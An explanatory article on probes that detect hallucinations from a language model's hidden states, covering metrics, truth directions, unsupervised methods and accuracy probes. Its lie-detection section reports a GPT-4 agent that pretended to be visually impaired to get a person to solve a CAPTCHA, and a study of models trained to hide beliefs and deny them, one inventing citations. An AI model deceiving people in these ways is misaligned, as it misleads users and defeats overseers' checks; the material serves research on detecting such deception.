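# Detecting hallucinated answers and entities with probes on a language model's hidden states

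## What a hallucination probe is and how its accuracy is measured

In research on language models, a hallucination is fluent output that is false, made up, or unsupported by a source given in the prompt. A hallucination probe is a small classifier that estimates the chance that a piece of text is a hallucination, using the internal numbers the language model computes while processing that text. In the basic version, researchers train only the classifier, on examples labeled by a person or another model, and leave the language model unchanged.

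Two alternatives to probes can work from text alone. Sampling-based uncertainty methods generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree, for instance by semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are across different meanings. Self-evaluation methods ask the model whether its own answer is correct.

### False against the world, or unsupported by a source

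The word "hallucination" covers two faults, and a probe that catches one may not catch the other. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, study one of them, factually false statements. They count a name, date or citation as hallucinated when a web search fails to support it.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) uses the second sense, in which hallucinations are "not necessarily factually incorrect, only ungrounded", meaning that the text in the prompt does not support them. The paper gives the example of a story in which a man named Deckard can finally buy his wife, Iran, a Nubian goat. The summary "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" contradicts the story. The summary "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" is true, but it still counts as a hallucination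 because the story neither states nor implies it.

An answer can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. That answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the prompt, and the reverse would be true if the model had answered 2001.

Terms for types of hallucination are not fully consistent across papers. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge, and *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) likewise distinguishes faithfulness hallucinations from factuality hallucinations. The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" vary more. CH-Wang and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if the source neither supports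 nor contradicts it, whereas in *The Map of Misbelief* the term means a gap in the model's knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. It affects a probe even more directly, because the probe is trained to detect whatever the labels mark. For example, labels based on CH-Wang and colleagues' definition would train a probe to flag the true sentence about the goat.

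### Hidden states

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A year such as 2002 may take two of them, "20" and "02". The model turns each token into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, describe what a standard layer does to that vector. An attention module first brings in information from other token positions. A feed-forward network then transforms each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling:

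vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. A text of 500 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 16,000 hidden states, each typically several thousand numbers long.

In the left-to-right models that chatbots use, the hidden state for a token depends only on the prompt and the response so far, so a probe can score a token as soon as the model has processed it. Researchers can also recover hidden states later by feeding the finished text back through the model, which CH-Wang and colleagues call forced decoding. This also works on text that the model did not generate.

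### Training a linear probe

The first step is to choose a layer and a token. Obeso and colleagues read the layer 95% of the way through the model, which would be layer 76 in a model with 80 layers. CH-Wang and colleagues instead trained a separate probe on every attention output and every feed-forward output, then used held-out data to choose the best. Their probes reached 95% of peak performance as early as layer 4. The choice of token depends on the task. A single token may be enough for a one-line answer, but to find errors inside a long text, the probe has to score every token.

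Obeso and colleagues labeled their data by having Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, mark and check the names, dates, numbers and citations in each response. Every token inside an unsupported span got the label 1, and all others got 0. CH-Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each response, and counted a token as hallucinated if at least two of them had marked it. Neither kind of label is fully reliable. A human who checked 50 of the spans in Obeso's data agreed with Claude 84% of the time. Strictly, a probe's accuracy figure measures its agreement with labels like these.

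With hidden states and labels in hand, the researcher fits the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the total, w·h + b, into a probability p that the token is hallucinated. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. The values of w and b start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for a token with label 1 (hallucinated) and −log(1 − p) for a token with label 0 (sound). A score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 on a hallucinated token but 2.3 on a sound one, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the adjustment. Geometrically, training searches for one direction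 in the space of hidden states that separates hallucinated tokens from sound ones.

The last step is to test the probe on items it has not seen. CH-Wang and colleagues used 70% of their data for training, 10% for decisions such as which layer to keep, and 20% for the final test. They kept the last two separate because a layer chosen for its score on the test data would look more accurate than it is. Obeso and colleagues also made sure that no trivia question appeared in both the training and the test set for the same model. They trained on tokens but reported results for whole entities, giving each entity the highest score of any token in it, so a high score on one wrong token, such as the "02" in a birth year, is enough to flag the whole entity.

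Obeso and colleagues also train a variant called the LoRA probe, which uses the same linear formula but adds small trained weight matrices (low-rank adapters) to the layers below the probe. The adapters raise accuracy, but unlike a plain linear probe, they can also change what the model writes.

### Small networks in place of a weighted sum

A multilayer probe puts one or more extra layers between the hidden state and the probability. It computes many weighted sums, passes each through a nonlinear function, and combines the results. CH-Wang and colleagues did not use an extra layer in their main probes, but they suggest one could be useful because each of its units could learn to detect a different type of hallucination.

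A nonlinear probe can memorise far more than a linear one. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 values to fit, while a network with a single middle layer of 256 units has about a million. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They gave the training items random labels, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, and subtracted its accuracy on that task from its accuracy on the real one. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, so some of a small network's extra accuracy may come from surface patterns in the training set. The check suits properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences, which are the subject of much of the work on hallucination.

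### Readable information need not be information the model uses

If a linear probe separates true answers from false ones almost perfectly, the hidden state contains information correlated with truth, and a weighted sum can extract it. Researchers train the probe after the language model has learned its task, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that information to pick its next word. Belinkov criticizes much early work for assuming that the model does.

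One way to test whether the model uses the probe's direction w is to subtract the part of the hidden state h that lies along w and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 for grammatical properties. According to Belinkov, high probe accuracy did not reliably go with a large drop in the model's performance after this subtraction. Barez and colleagues add that an unchanged output does not prove the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

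This is a smaller concern for a detector than it sounds. A detector can be useful without explaining why the model hallucinates, and Barez and colleagues accept early detection and triage as proper uses of probes. It still matters what the probe responds to. If it responds to the obscurity of the topic, for example, it will do well on test questions where obscure topics and errors occur together, and badly where they don't.

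### AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A probe outputs a score, and an answer is flagged if its score is above a chosen threshold. The most common measure of accuracy, AUROC (some papers write AUC), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores above a randomly chosen correct one. For example, if three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four correct ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The hallucinated answer scores higher in ten of those pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

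Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. *PARALLAX* (2026), an audit of hallucination benchmarks, checks a probe by randomly shuffling the test labels, which should lower its AUROC to about 0.50. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. An AUROC of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the probe is right 90% of the time.

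*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, uses AUROC as its primary metric, as do many other comparisons. AUROC's weakness is that it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all items. Recall at 10% false positives is the share of hallucinated items that score above a single threshold, set to wrongly flag one correct item in ten.

AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate can favor different probes. Obeso and colleagues tested both of their probes on a set of mathematics problems with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The LoRA probe had the higher AUROC (0.875 against 0.864), but at a 10% false-positive rate it caught 65% of the wrong solutions, while the plain linear probe caught 69%. Someone who plans to run a detector at a low false-positive rate would therefore choose the linear probe, despite its lower AUROC.

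CH-Wang and colleagues report a third measure, F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. F1 can mislead because it depends on how common hallucinations are. In their data, 28% of news summaries and 70% of dialogue responses contained at least one hallucination. A random guesser, tuned to do as well as possible, scored an F1 of 0.43 on the summaries and 0.79 on the dialogue, though its AUROC would have been 0.5 on both.

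### The same probe at different base rates

Precision is what a user of the detector notices, and neither AUROC nor recall at a fixed false-positive rate reveals it. It also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are hallucinated in the first place. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), on detectors for AI-generated images, states the general formula. With π for the base rate:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

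The best probes of Obeso and colleagues catch about 70% of fabricated entities in long text at 10% false positives. Applied to 1,000 entities, those two rates give the following:

| Share of entities fabricated | Fabricated and flagged | Correct but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 88% |
| 20% | 140 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 64% |
| 5% | 35 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 27% |

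The probe's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in every row, but it raises more false alarms when more of the entities are correct. The first row reflects the balanced test sets that researchers often use, as Obeso and colleagues did with their trivia questions, but few real uses of a language model would have an error rate that high. For half of its flags to be right in the last row, the probe would have to lower its false-positive rate from 10% to about 3.7% while still catching 70% of hallucinated entities.

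Base rates do vary this much. In *HalluScan* (2026), which tested compact models, the hallucination rate ranged from 2.5% on one set of multiple-choice questions to 93% on a set of deliberately misleading ones. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures the effect of base rates on the precision of a detector outside this field. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two collections in which 82% and 100% of items belonged to the target class. On a third collection, where only 10.5% of items belonged to that class, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicts.

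*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of academic citations, is the closest case to fabricated entities. If 2% of citations are fabricated, roughly 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. A benchmark's ranking of two tools at a given threshold does not depend on the base rate, so the ranking can carry over to a setting where the precision figures do not. This holds only if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and they may change on unfamiliar text.

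## Experiments on supplied true and false statements

The simplest way to look for truth in hidden states is to write sentences already known to be true or false, have a language model read them without generating any text, and train a probe on the resulting hidden states. The sentences come with no source text, so "false" means false about the world. The labels take little effort to produce and are nearly certain. Researchers also control the subject and grammar of every sentence, which they need to do because a probe can learn a topic or a turn of phrase instead of truth.

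### Testing on a topic the probe has not seen

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five topics, they turned tables of facts into sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row, such as 34. For the sixth, scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and their opposites, then dropped 48 that at least one of two human annotators questioned.

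Their method, SAPLMA, reads the hidden state at the last word of each sentence. Its classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and about 1.1 million trainable parameters. Later papers sometimes misdescribe it. For example, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, group it with logistic regression, a linear probe. To see how much the network could memorise, Azaria and Mitchell also trained it on shuffled labels. It reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training sentences, compared with 86.4% with the real labels.

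For the main test, they trained the classifier on five topics and measured its accuracy on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. Guessing would score 50%.

| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama-2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
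| Average | 71% | 83% |

Both columns show the result for whichever of five layers did best on the test, so they slightly overstate the method's performance. The other layers averaged 64% to 69% for OPT and 71% to 81% for Llama. Azaria and Mitchell guess that the models' training data contained more about cities and companies than about elements and animals.

Simpler methods did much worse. Showing OPT a few labeled examples and asking it whether the next sentence was true gave 54% accuracy, as did training the same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model. A sentence's probability was also a poor guide to its truth. OPT gives "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", perhaps because the first is a short and common phrase. SAPLMA scored the two sentences 0.03 and 0.62, where 1 means true.

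### Negation, and a direction for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, found that this kind of transfer fails easily. SAPLMA's probes failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that the probes may have learned how closely words are associated instead of whether a sentence is true. The two names in "The city of Paris is in France" are closely associated, and adding "not" makes the sentence false without removing that association, so a probe that had learned association would get negated sentences backwards.

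Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to separate the two. They used simple templates for statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, and which of two numbers is larger. They added negated versions of the city and Spanish sentences, a "smaller than" version of the number comparisons, and compound sentences joined by "and" or "or". They also used messier collections from earlier papers, including SAPLMA's company statements.

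To choose which hidden states to read, they ran Llama-2 models on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Replacing the states at the end of the sentence, including the one at the full stop, shifted the model's output towards "TRUE". In the 13-billion-parameter model, they read the hidden state that layer 15 produced at the full stop.

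Their preferred probe needs no gradual training. It averages the hidden states of the true sentences, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

θ = mean(true) − mean(false), and p = sigmoid(θ·h)

Here h is the hidden state after subtracting the overall mean, and p is the probability that the sentence is true. Logistic regression can miss this direction even when it classifies well. If another property, such as topic, has a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction, the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from that property's direction to separate the training examples more cleanly.

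Probes transferred well in the two larger models, which have 13 and 70 billion parameters. With every probing method used, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified more than 95% of the Spanish translation sentences correctly. Adding negated city sentences to the training set mainly improved accuracy on negated Spanish translation sentences. So training on negations answers the narrow form of the objection, at least for simple sentences.

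Further tests checked that the probes were not just detecting plausible text. In the negated Spanish set, true sentences tend to be less probable than false ones (the correlation between truth and log probability is −0.89 for the largest model). A probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets like this. Adding the direction θ to the hidden states also made the models label false sentences as true, which is evidence that θ can affect their output.

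Levinstein and Herrmann also object on conceptual grounds that, even if a model has beliefs, a probe may pick up some other property that coincides with truth in the training set. More training data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". A detector that had learned "commonly believed" would fail to flag popular misconceptions.

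### Training without labels

If the labels cause the ambiguity, one option is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the logical rule that, given a statement and its negation, exactly one of them is true.

For each yes-or-no question, the researchers make two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". They subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" state and do the same for "No", since otherwise the probe could simply read the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training reduces the sum of two penalties:

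consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a consistency penalty of 0.01 and a confidence penalty of 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. With only the consistency penalty, the probe could reach zero loss by always outputting 0.5, but the confidence penalty raises that loss to 0.25. Always outputting 0 would satisfy the confidence penalty, but the consistency penalty raises the loss to 1. The penalties don't determine which side of the probe's direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one.

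CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after correcting for each model's bias towards one label, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Several of the datasets asked about things other than facts, such as whether a film review was positive. Results for GPT-J, the only left-to-right model, were among the weakest, at 61.7% for CCS and 78.1% for the probe trained with labels.

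Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the best evidence in the paper that a probe can stay accurate when the output does not, but it comes from a single model.

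Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring the two penalties to zero without tracking truth. It can track any other yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by giving 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text for questions that do and the reverse for all others. In their experiments, CCS and similar methods found whatever property was most prominent in the hidden states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the texts (the final "Yes" or "No") and leaves the next most prominent, which may not be knowledge.

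*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives a partial reply. It found that probes on middle layers, trained with or without labels on examples a model answers truthfully, still worked on examples it answers untruthfully. This shows that the methods can find something close to knowledge, but it doesn't show how to tell when they have. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to still face one version of the problem, which is separating what the model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

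### Lies and honest errors

Much of this work is presented as lie detection, which differs from hallucination detection. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Marks and Tegmark cite a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent built on GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. In its private reasoning it had written, "I should not reveal that I am a robot."

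A model can hallucinate without such a belief. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that has begun a sentence with "Tiztoutine has a population of". It has to continue with a number, which will be a guess if its training data never included the figure. The hidden states could contain the truth that the output denies in the CAPTCHA case, but for Tiztoutine they contain no correct figure, so a probe can at best detect that one is missing. If a model has learned a popular misconception, a probe may find neither a denied truth nor a missing fact, because the model represents the false statement as true.

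A perfect lie detector would therefore flag neither the guess nor the misconception, and a probe that detects missing knowledge might not flag a lie about something the model knows well.

### Two tests of belief from 2026

According to Levinstein and Herrmann, whether language models have beliefs at all is largely an empirical question. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published an evaluation that shows how hard this question is to test. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might be repeating a phrase by reflex. The team surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

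They therefore trained 13 models of their own, all based on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. These models state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model's hidden belief is that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but when asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender. Another deliberately invents academic citations on AI safety, which a user would probably mistake for ordinary hallucinations.

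The paper compared these trained liars with models that were only prompted to lie about trivia they knew. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, for which chance is 0.5. One probe was trained on SAPLMA's statements, presented with instructions to be honest or deceptive. Another, designed for the study, reads the hidden state as the model answers "did you lie?". A third detector uses no hidden states, only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on unrelated follow-up questions.

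| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on SAPLMA's statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe trained on SAPLMA's statements still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (an AUROC of 0.75), but its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary text, was no longer useful. The probe also failed when a model that had not been trained to deceive was merely prompted to keep the gender secret, so deceptive training cannot be the only cause. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training did cause this probe's drop.

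A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored highest on the models trained to lie, at 0.82. But the comparison favors it, because the test included only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Any test of this kind is similarly circular, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still help as one of several tools in an audit.

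*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), a preliminary experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in November, tests Farquhar and colleagues' worry about simulated characters. Ghosh told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings shifted the same way, so they depended on the character as well as on the facts.

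Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the hidden states, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. Marks and Tegmark had changed answers by adding a truth direction. The two results are compatible, since adding a direction can alter the output even if the model normally relies on something else. Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona effect but less confident about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

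A related study, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, suggests a smaller shift. It had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared false claims that the figure would have accepted with equally false claims on the same topic that he would not have. Probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data scored the accepted claims as closer to true than the others, but still as false overall. How far a persona shifts a truth probe's scores may depend on the model, the prompt and the statements.

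### Errors the model did not make

High accuracy on supplied statements is weak evidence of how well a probe would catch a model's own errors. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements whose truth their models were very likely to understand, which suits their question about how models represent truth. Hallucinations, however, come disproportionately from subjects the model does not understand. They are also sentences the model was likely enough to write, whereas it would probably never have written a supplied falsehood such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34."

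Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b true statements, had it write a sentence after each, and kept 245 sentences that made factual claims. Three people checked these by searching the web, and a little under half were true. SAPLMA, trained on all six topics, classified 56% to 64% of the sentences correctly, depending on the layer. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of the new sentences to choose a higher threshold, between 0.81 and 0.91 instead of 0.5, which raised accuracy to between 65% and 71%. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, which they could not explain.

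Some of the loss may come from the labels, because sentences that a model writes freely are harder to judge true or false. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but the authors note that it is true in winter. SAPLMA also classified about 70% of the sentences as true, and the authors suspect that it did so for anything plausible. That would be a serious fault in a hallucination detector, because a model's false sentences are usually plausible.

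## Experiments on a model's own short answers

SAPLMA is less accurate on sentences that OPT wrote itself, and an obvious remedy is to train the probe on the model's own answers. The model answers thousands of questions, a program or another language model grades each answer, and the probe, called an accuracy probe, learns to predict the grade from the hidden states. Grading requires a reference answer for every training question, whereas probes trained to predict semantic entropy don't need one. A hallucination here is an answer that is false about the world, or in practice one that doesn't match the reference. Most papers use trivia questions, but some add mathematics and reasoning problems and so count any wrong answer as a hallucination.

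### Predicting from the question alone

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before answering it. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and graded them by comparing text strings. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "know" and 10 times labeled "don't know", so the target was in effect the model's success rate on that question. An extra output called a value head gave the probability at the last token of the question.

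Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) by fine-tuning the whole language model along with the head, so it is more a forerunner of today's probes than an example of one. This training could change the hidden states, whereas an ordinary probe can only use what they already contain. With the largest model, at 52 billion parameters, P(IK) separated the trivia questions that the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864.

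Training on trivia alone transferred well to arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.928, but poorly to three other tasks. The AUROC was 0.606 for predicting the last word of a story passage, 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.624 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding arithmetic, story passages and Python to the training data raised the AUROC for GSM8K to 0.752, even though the training data still had no GSM8K problems.

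P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% with a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The head had trained only on questions without added context, so it must have learned more than a list of obscure topics. But hints that led to a wrong answer on a GSM8K problem also raised P(IK), though less than good hints did.

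### The tokens that contain the answer

A score computed from the question cannot reflect what the model then writes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied which part of the finished response a probe should use. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, without setting a length for the answers, and trained linear probes on different layers and tokens.

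Probes worked best at the exact answer tokens, a position that earlier papers had overlooked. Orgad and colleagues define these as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they are the tokens of "Hartford". The researchers used an instruction-tuned language model to find them. The table gives the AUROC for two of the four models on trivia, mathematics, and Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to.

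| Token probed | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, Winobias | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, Winobias | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Second-to-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
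| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Probes at the exact answer scored highest in every column, 0.02 to 0.18 above the next best position. On nearly all the datasets, the probes' accuracy was high just after the question, fell as the model wrote its lead-in, peaked at the exact answer and rose again slightly towards the end.

The model processes text from left to right, which explains much of this. At the end of the question, the hidden state can reflect whether the model is generally able to answer, but the model has not yet answered "Hartford" or "New Haven". By the last token of the response, the text may have moved on to the city's history. The hidden state can first reflect the whole answer at the answer's last token, which would also explain why that token worked better than the answer's first. Including the answer may not help if the probe reads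 a badly chosen token. With Mistral on trivia, both probes at the end of the response did worse than the probe that used only the question.

### Transfer between tasks

Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROC values were above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence of a general truth signal than it appears, because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success, so that an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. Someone using the detector on a new task would need labeled examples to know whether to reverse the scores.

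Orgad and colleagues also compared the probes with a much simpler detector, which takes the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The probes rarely beat this detector on datasets they were not trained on. The exceptions were mostly cases where the training and test datasets call for similar skills, such as recalling facts or applying common sense. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth and no universal one.

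The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because a probe trained on one dataset may learn features specific to that dataset even if a more general signal exists. Kadavath and colleagues improved results on GSM8K by training on more tasks, which suggests that narrow training data is part of the problem, though they trained the whole model rather than only a probe.

### Right answers the model did not give

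A probe that detects wrong answers might also help select correct ones. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe scored as most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on trivia, Winobias and mathematics compared with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Accuracy improved little on questions the model usually got right, but it rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer, alternated between a right and a wrong one, or gave many different answers.

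Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's hidden states can identify the correct answer even when the model repeatedly generates a wrong one. The size of the largest gains partly reflects how they grouped the questions. If a model gives the same wrong answer at least half the time, greedy decoding will usually give that answer too, so almost any other selection method could improve on it. The overall rise in accuracy is better evidence because it shows that the probe can rank different answers to the same question, which a measure of the question's difficulty could not do. The probe could select the right answer only if it was among the 30, so the gains are limited to facts the model could already produce some of the time. Orgad and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors.

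The researchers also trained probes to predict how the model would behave over the 30 samples. Across the four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer. The hidden states apparently reveal scattered guessing much more clearly than a repeated mistake. These probes sorted questions by type, so the results don't directly measure how many repeated mistakes an accuracy probe would catch, but they suggest that it may miss popular misconceptions.

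### Before the answer and after it

A probe that works before the model answers could prevent a bad answer, so it matters how much accuracy is lost by probing that early. In *DRIFT* (first titled *HALT*), Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on one middle layer of each of three models, with GPT-4o grading a single answer to each question. One version of the detector reads the hidden states of the question's tokens, and the other reads those of both the question and the answer. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC from the question alone, followed by the AUROC with the answer included.

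| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.94 | 0.84, 0.89 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.83, 0.88 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams) | 0.71, 0.78 | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.75, 0.76 |
| WebQuestions | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.80, 0.83 |

Access to the answer improved the probes' results in every setting, by about 0.04 on average. All the figures come from the best layer for each setting, so they are somewhat optimistic. On trivia, the gain was 0.05 to 0.07, close to the differences of 0.06 and 0.09 in Orgad's table between probing at the end of the question and at the exact answer. Orgad's gains were much larger on mathematics and Winobias, at 0.10 to 0.23, perhaps because those questions reveal less about whether the model will answer incorrectly. However, the exam questions in MMLU-Pro also require several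 steps of reasoning, and they show no similarly large gain.

A detector can also read the hidden states while the model is still writing. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that the detector's AUROC on MMLU-Pro with Qwen rose steadily, by 4.9 points in total, as they let it see more of the answer, from the first 5% of the tokens to all of them.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* that a better probe can make up for reading the hidden states early. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input, usually at the beginning, as if they were extra words. Training adjusts these vectors together with a linear probe, while the model's weights stay fixed. The vectors change the hidden states of later tokens, which makes the relevant information easier for the probe to read. Because this change can also affect the answer, the detector needs its own pass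 through the model unless the user accepts that effect.

The PEP experiments used three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, GSM8K and medical exam questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, PEP, reading before the model answered, beat a plain linear probe that read the second-to-last token after the model answered. The two probes differ in more than timing, and the second-to-last token may not be the best place to read, so this result doesn't show that the answer adds nothing.

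### A wrong answer or a hard question

A question-only probe gives the same score to every answer the model might produce to a question, so it cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones. It can still have a high AUROC when answers to different questions are evaluated together. Suppose a model gets nine of ten sampled answers right on an easy question and one of ten right on a hard one, and the probe gives every answer to the hard question a higher hallucination score than every answer to the easy one. Of the 100 possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, the probe ranks 81 correctly and one backwards. The other 18 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90.

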